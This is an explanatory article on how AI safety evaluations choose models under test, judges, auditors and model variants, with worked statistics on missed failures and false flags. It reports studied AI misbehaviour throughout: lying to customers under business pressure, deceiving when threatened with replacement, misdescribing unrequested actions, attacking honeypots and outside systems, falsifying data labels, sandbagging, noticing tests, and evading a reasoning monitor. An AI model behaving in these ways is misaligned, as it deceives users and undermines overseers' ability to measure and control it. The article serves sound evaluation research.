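# Choosing the models under test and the judge models in AI safety evaluations

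## What an evaluation pipeline contains and how a failure can be missed

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves in ways that could do harm, such as deceiving the people who use it or helping someone build a weapon. The evaluators put the model into prepared situations, record what it does and count how often it fails. Other AI models now do much of the judging, because an evaluation can easily produce more conversations than people can read. Most reported failure rates therefore depend on which models the evaluators test and which model they use as the judge.

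A *probe* is a set of test cases aimed at one kind of failure, and the *model under test* is the model whose behaviour the probe examines. Some evaluations use another model, the *auditor*, to write or conduct the conversation with the model under test, while others use fixed prompts written by the evaluators. The *transcript* is the full record of one test run. A *judge* is a model that reads the transcript and gives a verdict or a score. Some evaluations use a *panel* of several judges and combine their verdicts.

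Before model judges, safety work relied on static datasets and classifiers for toxic text, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). Model judges came into general use after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues showed that strong models such as GPT-4 agreed closely with human raters on the general quality of answers. Specialised safety judges such as Llama Guard and standard benchmarks such as HarmBench followed.

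### One test case from start to finish

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced a benchmark called KnownLieBench. In one case, the model under test plays a shop's service agent, and a customer wants a refund to the card they paid with. The shop's policy and the customer's record both establish that the shop owes this refund. The model's private instructions give it a business reason to keep the money in-house, but nobody tells it to lie.

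Before the conversation starts, the same model answers a neutral question about whether this customer has a right to the refund. Only cases where it answers correctly count towards the result, since a model that has misread the policy is mistaken, not lying. The conversation then runs for at most ten agent turns, with GPT-4o mini playing a customer who can look up the policy and challenge what the agent says. GPT-4o mini does part of an auditor's work here, but it does not design the test.

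The agent might now invent a rule about opened packages and refuse. The judge, GPT-5.1, reads the dialogue and the facts of the case, then fills in twelve fields, including whether the agent made a false claim and the exact words of that claim. Ordinary code turns those fields into a verdict, and it counts a lie only if the quoted words appear in one of the agent's lines. The reported rate is the share of eligible cases in which the agent lied, averaged with equal weight over eight areas of customer service. The simulated customer and the judge together cost a little over one cent per conversation, which partly explains why evaluators like model judges.

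### Where a failure drops out of sight

An evaluation may find no failure simply because the tested model does not have it. With the business incentive alone, GPT-5.5 never lied in KnownLieBench, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 52% to 54% of cases, depending on how trusting the customer was at the start. Judge error can explain few of DeepSeek's lies, because the same model produced false claims in only 2.1% of control conversations without the incentive. An evaluator who tested only GPT-5.5 would have learned that it did not lie under these conditions, but not whether the probe can detect lying or whether DeepSeek lies.

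An evaluation can also miss a failure that a model has because the test cases never elicit it. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 test cases, each written in two versions. The neutral version describes a routine task. The other keeps the same facts, materials and tools but adds an inducement to deceive, such as a threat of replacement or a gap in the checking. On long, many-step tasks, GPT 5.6-Sol deceived in 1.5% of neutral cases and 47.8% of induced ones, while Grok 4.5 went from 3.1% to 99.6%. The inducements also changed how the models ranked. Claude Sonnet 5 deceived far more often than Grok 4.5 in neutral cases, at 53.1%, but less often in induced ones, at 78.6%.

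Pushing a model as hard as possible is not always useful, because the extra failures may be of a different kind from the ones evaluators meant to measure. KnownLieBench has a further setting in which the agent is explicitly ordered to deny the refund and give a false explanation. With the least trusting customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of cases under the incentive and in 88% under the order, but the higher figure mostly measures obedience.

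An auditor that runs the conversation can also spoil the test by never setting up a valid scenario. The auditing tool Petri therefore has its judge score the quality of the audit as well as the model's behaviour, and its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, advises users to check the audit scores first. A model that suspects it is being tested is harder to deal with, and its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was in a test, which complicated comparisons with other models.

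Finally, a failure can be visible in the transcript and still be missing from the reported rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's agent for taking food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

For the most part, the judge detected the problems. In 125 of 220 conversations with the same agent, it wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of those notes, 114 described trouble with the contents of the cart or with the step where the customer confirms the order. The scoring rubric had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. The gate never used the judge's scores and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks.

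The judge was also weaker on faults that show up only when several turns are compared than on faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language. Zhang and colleagues graded this in words such as "medium" and "very low", so it is a rough pattern rather than a measured difference, and it comes from one ordering agent. The wiring fault, though, could happen in any pipeline, and a mild case occurred in KnownLieBench. When Claude Haiku 4.5 served as an alternative judge, it sometimes returned malformed output, and the software scored those conversations as containing no lie.

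### The chance of catching a rare failure

If the wiring works, the remaining losses fit into one product:

chance of a correct flag in one run = (rate at which the failure occurs in the test) × (judge's sensitivity)

*Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags. The failure rate in the test is the rate for this model in these situations, so it already reflects the choice of both model and probe. If either the failure rate or the sensitivity is zero, their product is zero, and the evaluation will catch no real failures however many runs it includes.

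Take a model that fails in 1% of runs and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8. The chance of a correct flag in one run is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The chance of no correct flag in 100 independent runs is (1 − 0.008)^100, or about 45%, which leaves

1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 55%

for at least one. So a hundred runs with a decent judge are only slightly better than a coin toss at turning up this failure. It would take about 373 runs to raise the chance to 95%.

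The formula also helps in deciding what to improve. A perfect judge would raise the 55% only to 63%. A probe that made the same model fail in 5% of runs instead of 1% would raise it to 98% with the same judge. Xu and colleagues measured far larger increases than that, so when a failure is rare in the test, improving the probe is often more useful than improving the judge.

All this assumes that the judge's misses fall at random, which may not be true. A judge can have an average sensitivity of 0.8 because it always catches four kinds of lie and never catches a fifth. If the model under test tells only lies of the fifth kind, the judge will catch none of them.

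An evaluator who sees zero flags can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a rule for surgical complications that also applies here. If a complication has not happened in *n* operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. Zero flags in 100 runs are therefore compatible with a true flag rate of up to about 3%. Since the judge catches only four fifths of the failures, the failure rate could be as high as 3% ÷ 0.8, or 3.75%. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the limit would be 15%. To lower the limit to one failure in a thousand, an evaluator with the better judge would need about 3,750 runs without a flag.

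That is all a zero rules out, and only for situations like those in the probe. It does not exclude a much higher rate under pressure that the probe never applied, or rare failures, which matter once a model has many users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that a model may respond safely throughout a small beta test and still give out dangerous information among billions of requests. A failure that occurs once in a million requests would almost certainly not appear in a hundred runs, but a billion requests would produce about a thousand of them. Statistical correction does not help either. Zhang and colleagues noted that the usual formula for recovering a true rate from a judge's verdicts breaks down when the gate reports no failures, because it has no signal to work from.

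### False flags

The judge can also flag an acceptable transcript as a failure. The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable transcripts that it flags. (*Specificity*, a common term in the literature, is one minus this rate.) The *flagged rate* is the share of all transcripts that the judge flags, rightly or wrongly, before any correction. The table applies these definitions to 10,000 transcripts, with a true failure rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%.

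| | Real failure | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 80 (correct flags) | 495 (false flags) | 575 |
| Judge passes it | 20 (missed failures) | 9,405 (correct passes) | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 80 ÷ 100, or 80%, from the "Real failure" column, and the false-positive rate is 495 ÷ 9,900, or 5%, from the "Acceptable" column. The judge flags 575 of the 10,000 transcripts, or 5.75%, which is nearly six times the true failure rate, and only about one flag in seven marks a real failure. The judge is not especially bad, but there are 99 acceptable transcripts for every failure, so wrongly flagging 5% of the acceptable ones produces more flags than catching 80% of the failures. In this example, false flags outnumber correct ones once the false-positive rate passes about 0.8%.

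In general,

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same relation for a judge that marks answers as correct, so the paper's labels need swapping for a judge that flags failures. It also shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. For the judge in the table, the flagged rate overstates the problem when the true rate is below 20% and understates it when the true rate is higher. Safety evaluators mostly look for rare behaviors, so overstatement is the usual danger, at least with a judge that catches most failures.

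The 55% in the earlier example was the chance of at least one *correct* flag. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance of at least one flag in those 100 runs, correct or not, is above 99%, and it would be almost as high for a model that never failed. So somebody has to read the flagged transcripts before a flag counts as a discovery.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how a judge's false positives can distort tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. These tests commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the responses it obtains as harmful. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so a judge with a false-positive rate of only 0.1% would produce about ten false flags even if every response were harmless. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate when scored by the judge, but the lowest after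 the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that human labellers had confirmed.

Papers define "false-positive rate" differently, and the definition can change the figure greatly. When validating judges, KnownLieBench uses the term for the share of a judge's *lie verdicts* that human annotators rejected, which was 9.3% for GPT-5.1. By that definition, the judge in the table would have a false-positive rate of 86% rather than 5%.

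### Two meanings of "matched"

Writers on evaluation use "matched" in two ways. It can mean that a model suits the risk under study. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, suits a probe of lying under commercial pressure because it does lie in that situation, so the probe has something to detect. For a probe of weapons knowledge, the suitable choice might be a version of a model without its usual refusals.

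When two models differ in only one respect, the one without the fault or change under study is the *matched baseline*. KnownLieBench used such pairs when it gave Llama-3.1-8B extra training, in some runs to favour the customer and in others to favour the company, and compared each result with the original model on the same held-out cases. One form of the honesty training, which favoured the customer, clearly reduced lying. Training in the company's favour did not raise it by more than chance could explain. Without the original model for comparison, a high rate of lying after that training could have been mistaken for its effect, since Llama-3.1-8B already lied in nearly half of the cases in the main test.

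A model can suit an evaluation but be poorly matched to the model it is compared with. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro suits the lying probe, but GPT-5.5 is not a matched baseline for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two models come from different developers and differ in far more than their honesty, so we can't tell from the gap between their rates what caused it.

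## Assigning models under test to risk probes

In a *crossed design*, evaluators run every probe on every model under test, under the same conditions. The term also applies to judges when every judge scores every transcript. In a *matched design*, evaluators choose the version of the model that suits each probe's risk question. To learn whether a model knows how to grow a dangerous virus, for example, they need a version that won't refuse to answer. They need the publicly available chatbot, including its filters, to learn whether a member of the public could get that knowledge out of it.

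A crossed table lets evaluators compare models, but if they use one version of each model for its whole row, that version will be wrong for some columns. For example, a model that refuses every question about viruses gets a low knowledge score even if it knows the answers. A matched table avoids this mistake, but its scores may come from different versions tested under different conditions, which makes it hard to rank the models. It also leaves some cells empty, so evaluators may miss an unexpected failure in a combination they didn't test.

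Evaluators can combine the designs by choosing a version for each column and running every model in that version. This is probably the best arrangement where it is possible, but a column on dangerous knowledge then needs a non-refusing version of every model in the table, which outside evaluators often can't get.

### Petri 2.0 as a crossed design

Each of Petri's *seed instructions* gives the auditor a scenario to play out with the model under test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared models by running all 181 seeds on each one twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1, which produced 362 transcripts per model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then each judged every transcript once, for a total of 1,086 judgments per model. The judges rated dimensions such as deception of the user and cooperation with misuse, and Anthropic published each model's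 average on each dimension, on a scale from 0 to 1.

All models had equally difficult seeds and the same judges, so the differences between rows are fairly easy to interpret. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, though, because the auditor reacts to what each model does, and no two models have the same conversation. A judge may also make more errors on some models than on others.

Anthropic found that newer models mostly did better than their predecessors, and that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. When the researchers read its transcripts, they found that it did things nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when the user asked, more often than any other model in the test. The test revealed this without anyone having to suspect Grok 4 beforehand, which is the main argument for running every model on every probe.

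This breadth leaves few runs in each cell, because each seed ran only once per auditor. If a model misbehaves in one out of ten runs of a particular scenario, the chance that it does so at least once in two runs is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Adding judges does not raise this chance, because they all read the same two transcripts.

Anthropic treats the scores as meaningful mainly in relation to each other, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds give a model an opening for the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. Suppose 20 of the 181 seeds offer a real opportunity to deceive, and one model deceives in half of them and another in a quarter. Their rates over the whole set are 5.5% (10 ÷ 181) and 2.8% (5 ÷ 181). If somebody adds 20 more such seeds, the rates rise to 10% and 5%, although neither model has changed and the first still deceives twice as often as the second.

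Even the ratio holds only if the new seeds elicit misbehavior from both models as the old ones did. A different seed library could therefore change Petri's ranking, as the inducements in *DecepEval* changed the order of Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5.

A model may also score low because it never noticed the opportunity, and such a score is not evidence of restraint. Anthropic rewrote the older seeds and added a filter on implausible auditor behaviour to make the scenarios look less like tests. On Claude models, the two measures together cut the rate at which models remarked on being tested by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took less initiative. Judging by the transcripts, some had apparently overlooked or ignored the planted opportunity, which now came later in the conversation and among duller material.

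### Reasoning settings

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can often choose how much they reason. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic turned reasoning off by default in its own models and OpenAI's, hoping to draw out more varied behaviour. That makes sense in a search for failures but is less suitable for comparing developers. Anthropic mentions the setting only for these two developers' models, so it may explain part of a gap between Claude and Grok.

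Later results show that reasoning effort matters, though not always in the same direction. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research reported that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 41.1% of the time at very high effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, which made good behaviour harder to trust at the higher setting. In another test, OpenAI secretly instructed Astra to break out of a flawed sandbox while it worked on an ordinary coding task. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning was harder to evade at higher effort, because the model had more chances to mention the secret task.

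OpenAI reports most of its alignment results for Astra at maximum effort, and when it published the card it had no plans to offer the model without reasoning. An evaluator who wants to know what users will encounter should use settings that users can choose. Runs with reasoning off are still useful as an extra search for failures, as long as the evaluator reports them separately.

### Which variants developers test

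A system card is a developer's public report on the tests of a new model. Recent cards distinguish several variants of the same model. A *helpful-only* version lacks some or all of the training to refuse harmful requests. The *release model* has had the full training, and evaluators can run it alone or with the finished product's *safeguards*, such as classifiers that block dangerous answers. A *snapshot*, or checkpoint, is a copy that the developer saved during training.

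The table gives examples from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Risk question | Variant under test | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help an expert develop a novel biological threat? | Helpful-only version, usually alongside the standard one | OpenAI, Astra |
| How well could the model run a covert influence campaign? | Helpful-only version | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 |
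| Does the model assist malicious requests when it works as an agent? | Model without the extra production safeguards | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 |
| Can attackers get dangerous help despite the defences? | Model together with its safeguards | OpenAI, Astra |
| Does the model deceive or sabotage? | Near-final version | Apollo Research, Astra |
| How would the model behave in the company's own coding work? | Model in the production coding tool, with its usual system prompt | OpenAI, Astra |

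SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks, used different variants of Astra to answer different questions. It measured virology knowledge on a pre-release version with the production classifiers off. It used the helpful-only version to test how well the model could evade biosecurity screening and reproduce biological AI models from published papers. It measured refusals on a configuration with safeguards on, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. That refusal rate would be a very inaccurate estimate for the helpful-only version, even though both are variants of Astra.

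Sometimes one model has two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A finding about what the underlying model knows should apply to both, but a finding about what users can extract in biology or cybersecurity applies only to the configuration tested.

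Evaluators can also mix snapshots on purpose. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* by thezvi quotes that model's system card on a check of the dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, or low helpfulness. Anthropic wanted to see whether the models had been holding back, which would make their scores understate what they could do.

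### What a mismatch does to the result

A model that refuses a task can easily be mistaken for one that is unable to do it. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, while the helpful-only version took part but remained well below the level needed to run an autonomous operation. Both results are reassuring, but only the second is evidence about ability, because the trained model's refusal would have looked the same even if the helpful-only version had run the campaign expertly.

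OpenAI ran into this problem with a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on biology, for which it uses an expert score of 80% as a warning threshold. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused a very large number of the questions. When OpenAI counted all refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. Astra's true ability lies somewhere between these figures, so it could be above or below the threshold.

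SecureBio corrects for refusals differently, by leaving refused questions out of the calculation. On OpenAI's figures, refusals made up 90.00 − 63.33 = 26.67% of the questions, so this method would give

63.33 ÷ (100 − 26.67) ≈ 86%

Scoring a model only on the questions it answered assumes that it would have done as well on those it refused, which is doubtful if it refused the hardest or most specialised ones. OpenAI's figure of 90% is a deliberate upper limit. Neither correction is as good as testing a version of the model that answers the questions.

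A helpful-only version of a model does not necessarily score higher than the standard version. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the standard Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test about coronaviruses entering cells, the standard version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45. OpenAI does not explain the differences, and they could be noise. It reported the higher score for the protein test, which is a sensible rule for estimating how dangerous a model could be.

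Using a helpful-only model to estimate what users can do with a product exaggerates the risk to the public. The model will provide things that an ordinary user could get only by getting past the released model's training and the product's filters. The result is still relevant to someone worried that an attacker will steal the model or retrain it to remove its refusals.

Smaller configuration changes can also alter a comparison. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. Users get the policy by default.

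| Share of runs with a misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 19.7% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Without the policy, Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's, but with the policy it was less than three times Astra's. Luna did slightly worse than Sol without the policy and slightly better with it. The small gap between Luna and Sol may mean little, but Astra's lead shrank substantially. So even a properly crossed comparison holds only for the configuration the evaluators used.

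Testing a snapshot from partway through training can give misleading results, because further training can change the property being tested. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control what its written reasoning reveals increased during reinforcement learning. An early snapshot would have made the model look easier to monitor than it turned out to be.

Snapshots can, however, expose a fault in a probe. In one protein test, the model had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target, without knowing how many did. Some interim checkpoints inferred that there was exactly one, because the name of an environment variable included "single_true". The finished Astra scored 0.0% on this test, so nobody could have found the leak from its score. OpenAI found it by reading transcripts and has since retired the test.

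### How the sample of models changes the finding

Whether an evaluation finds a behaviour in "AI models" depends on which models it includes. OpenAI gave five of its models the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model proves success by capturing a hidden string. OpenAI also planted a second string as a honeypot in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the models were not supposed to attack. At maximum effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the honeypot in 59.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna never tried to exploit it.

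Two of the five models therefore showed the behaviour. An evaluator who picked one model at random would have had a 40% chance of picking one of these two. The chance of including at least one of them rises to 70% with two models (1 − 3/5 × 2/4) and 90% with three. But few evaluators pick at random, and one who chose the three newest models would have found nothing, because only the two oldest showed the behaviour.

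With a large pool of models, the calculation is simpler. If a share *s* of them has a fault, the chance that a random sample of *m* models includes at least one of these is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

When one model in five has the fault, a single model reveals it 20% of the time and three models about 49% of the time. It takes 14 models to reach 95%. All this assumes that the probe and the judge never miss. Suppose instead that each affected model has only a 55% chance of producing a correct flag, as in the earlier example with 100 runs. Three models then find the fault with a probability of

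1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.55)³ ≈ 30%

The formula also treats each model as a separate draw. Models of the same generation from one developer share much of their training, so testing three of them may add little more information than testing one. In the honeypot test, the five models behaved rather like two draws, one per generation, at least in whether the fault was present.

The number of runs also matters. Apollo Research tested whether models would falsify data labels in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification from Astra. Running every model the same number of times on every probe can therefore miss a fault that a model has at a low rate, even though the design looks fair.

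A zero on one probe also does not guarantee a zero on a similar one. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the task description did not specify whether using the internet was allowed, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 samples, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the description ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 samples.

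The comparison with the honeypot test is imperfect because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced its actions. But both tests concern a model that attacks systems outside its task because the task is too hard, and a table with only OpenAI's honeypot results would have shown a zero for Astra. OpenAI warned that the zero was limited evidence about other tasks.

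### Incomplete tables

Many pairs of model and safety benchmark have no published result. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) listed which of 24 prominent models had public results on five safety benchmarks. Of the 120 pairs, 17 had a full evaluation, nine had a result for an earlier version of the model, and 94 had no result. Thirteen of the models had no results on any of the five benchmarks.

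The available results also tended to cluster by developer. Only three models, all Claude models from Anthropic, had results on a benchmark built from Anthropic's own red-teaming data. The only full results on HarmBench were for OpenAI models. Readers therefore couldn't use either benchmark to tell whether a current Claude model was safer than a current GPT model. Kaiyom and colleagues responded by running all five benchmarks on all 24 models.

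Those models are now obsolete, but gaps still arise in much the same way. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access for its capability tests. It examined whether the model might speed up AI research and said it had not assessed the model's alignment. Someone who knows only that METR tested Opus 5.5 could easily fill in the alignment cell by mistake.

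Cells also go out of date when a probe changes. OpenAI published Astra's card on September 3, 2026, and by September 22 it had slightly revised several alignment tests. On the revised tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of honeypot attacks rose from 55.4% to 59.6%, and its rate of attempts to get round a blocked command rose from 5% to 7.3%. These changes are modest, but as large as some differences that people read as progress between models. OpenAI was right to rerun Astra on the new versions, since copying its old scores into the new table would have mixed two versions of a probe in one column.

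*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators can't make scores from separate benchmarks comparable by putting them on a common scale, because the benchmarks also use different models and procedures. Within each domain, its framework puts every model through three tests under one protocol. Multiple-choice questions measure the model's dangerous knowledge. A red-team agent presses the model over several turns to test how well it resists. A separate set of open-ended questions measures how usable the model's dangerous answers are when it complies. This set is separate because a model that rarely gives in to the red-team agent would leave too few answers to score.

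A small language model first sorts the resulting records into categories, and a larger one then judges them against a rubric for the domain. Jin and colleagues also distinguish refusals by the model from replies that the provider's systems silently dropped. The rate of silent drops reached 78.6% in the worst case, and separating them from refusals changed how the models ranked on expected harm. Without this distinction, an evaluator could mistake the effect of a provider's filter for a refusal by the model.

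Among twelve commercial models tested in chemistry and biology, those with similar knowledge differed greatly in how well they resisted, and those that resisted best did not give less usable answers when they complied. The correlations between the three measures ranged from about 0.33 to 0.56. These estimates are rough because they come from only twelve models, but the correlations are too weak to justify guessing a model's missing result on one test from its results on the other two.

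FUSE's cybersecurity pilot covers only three models. Its scores are also better for ranking than for measuring absolute risk, because its judge scored about 18 to 24 points higher than human experts on a 100-point scale. Petri's scores have the same limitation because its mix of scenarios is arbitrary.

### An order of decisions for a new probe

The order matters, because the choice of variant limits which comparisons are possible later.

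1. **Decide what the question is about.** If it concerns what a model is able to do, use a helpful-only version and keep the release model's score as a check. If it concerns what the model tends to do, use the release model without outer filters. If it concerns what people can get from the product, test the product with its safeguards on.

2. **Find out which variants are available.** Apollo took GPT-5.5 as its comparison for Astra's awareness of being tested, because it had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the right variant is out of reach, narrow the question or report a range, as OpenAI did for refusals.

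3. **Try a draft on a model that is likely to fail.** Anthropic suggests older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for testing new Petri seeds, because they misbehave more readily. Known-fault models allow a stricter version of this check.

4. **Choose the models for the full run.** To compare models, give them all the same variant, probe version and settings. To search for a failure anywhere, spread the sample across developers and generations, and include the direct predecessor of the model that matters most.

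5. **Fix the reasoning setting.** Start with one that users will have, and add others if the budget allows.

6. **Decide which cells to leave empty, and write down why before the results come in.** OpenAI did not run its tests for the highest level of biological risk on GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the level beneath. That is reasonable for abilities, where a model that struggles with the easier tests will probably struggle with the harder ones. It does not work for behaviour. In an OpenAI test with a message board full of improper instructions, the more capable Astra never carried them out, but GPT-6 Sol did so in 11% of the samples in which it found the board.

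## Checking probes on models with known faults

When a new probe produces no flags, the model under test may not have the fault, or the probe may be unable to find it, in which case more runs won't help. To tell which, the evaluator needs a model known to have the fault. Researchers therefore build *known-fault models*, called model organisms in the literature, by deliberately giving an ordinary model a particular fault. If the probe misses the fault there too, its clean results on other models are very weak evidence that they don't have it.

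Agreement between judges is no substitute for this check. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) points out that judges that share a bias will agree on a useless signal. To test their scoring rubric, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each prompt held the model to a known position, so the researchers could check whether the rubric ranked the five versions in the expected order.

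### Comparing a faulty model with its baseline

The evaluator runs the same probe on the known-fault model and its matched baseline, with the same auditor, judge, settings and number of runs, and compares how often each model is flagged. The auditor and judge must not know which model has the fault. If a system prompt creates the fault, the evaluator must remove that prompt from everything the auditor and judge read, or the judge could identify the faulty model from the first lines of the transcript.

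It is worth confirming that a model has the fault before testing a probe on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes two checks on models trained to please a particular authority. The researchers asked each model directly whose approval it aimed for, and scored its behaviour in scenarios it had not seen in training. The model trained to please its grader named the grader in 99% of its answers to the direct questions.

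The baseline matters because a judge may flag a great many transcripts from any model. A judge that flagged 30% of everything would flag 30% of the faulty model's transcripts, which could look like a successful detection until the evaluator saw the same 30% for the baseline. Subtracting one model's flagged rate from the other's, using the earlier formula, gives

gap in flagged rates = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × (faulty model's true rate − baseline's true rate)

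as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. With a sensitivity of 0.8, a false-positive rate of 0.05, and true rates of 60% and 10%, the gap is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5 percentage points.

The formula also shows that the gap can disappear if the judge is no more likely to flag a failure than an acceptable transcript, if the scenarios never bring out the fault, or if the baseline has the fault too. In the last case, nothing is wrong with the probe. The flagged rates alone aren't enough to tell which of these has happened, so someone has to read transcripts.

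A small gap can also be chance. With 50 runs per model and flagged rates of 20% and 10%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.1 × 0.9/50) ≈ 7 percentage points

so a gap of 10 points could easily be noise. If the rates were 40% and 10%, the gap would be nearly four standard errors.

### Bloom's test on ten faults

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, reported a test of this kind on their open-source tool, which builds a probe from a written description of a behaviour. Bloom works in four stages:

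1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and any example transcripts, and works out how the behaviour might show itself and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes detailed scenarios, including the simulated user and the situation of the model under test.
3. **Rollout.** An auditor plays out each scenario with the model under test, simulating the user and the results of any tools.
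4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present, and another model summarises the whole set.

The researchers used system prompts to install ten faults, including flattery, defending the dignity of inanimate objects, and quietly doing poor work on AI safety research. The baseline was the same model without the prompt. They normally used Claude Sonnet 4 for both, but switched to Claude Sonnet 3.7 if Sonnet 4 was already known to have the fault. They ran three suites of 50 runs on each model and counted a run as showing the behaviour if it scored 7 or more. Neither the auditor nor the judge saw the prompt that created the fault.

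Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten faulty models from their baselines, and example transcripts did not noticeably widen the gaps. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the baseline did promote itself about as often as the faulty model, so this result counts neither for nor against the probe. A proper test would need a baseline that promotes itself less.

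Some other baselines also misbehaved often. According to Bloom's own summaries, one showed worrying emotional engagement with users in 40% of scenarios. The model made to be unduly optimistic scored 7 or more in only 24% of its runs. So "separated" means that the flagged rates differed clearly, even if the faulty model sometimes behaved well and the baseline sometimes misbehaved.

This was also a fairly easy test, because the researchers used the same description to install each fault and to build the probe for it. Evaluators looking for an unknown fault don't have such an exact description. Faults installed by prompt can also show up where they don't belong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food in conversations about food. Models given their quirk by prompt showed it in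 up to 12.5% of responses to unrelated requests, while those given it by training averaged 0.14%.

### The auditor changes what the probe finds

Gupta and colleagues then tested three of the faults with four different auditors, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios and judged all the transcripts. One of the faults made the model steadily more peppy as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 as auditor, the average scores of the faulty model and its baseline differed by only about 1 point on the ten-point scale, compared with about 6 for the other auditors. Someone who had used only GPT-5 as auditor might have concluded that the judge couldn't recognise the fault, when the problem was in the conversations it was given to judge.

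Opus 4.1 produced the widest separation as auditor, although it may have benefited from running its own scenarios and judging the results. GPT-5 seemed to the researchers to be better at simulating complex technical environments, such as coding tasks. A successful check therefore applies only to the auditor used in it, and an evaluator who switches auditors should repeat the check.

The auditor's reasoning effort can also affect the results. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by their tendency to favour themselves when they were supposed to be neutral, and repeated the ranking with the models running the evaluation set to four levels of effort. Agreement between the rankings was 0.38 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Unrelated rankings would agree at least that much about one time in five. Agreement was higher when the researchers varied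 the number of example transcripts (0.66) or the conversation length (0.63).

They also reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four in nearly all configurations. But it can't have ranked first outright at all four levels of effort, because that alone would have made W at least 0.6.

### Faults that appear only under certain conditions

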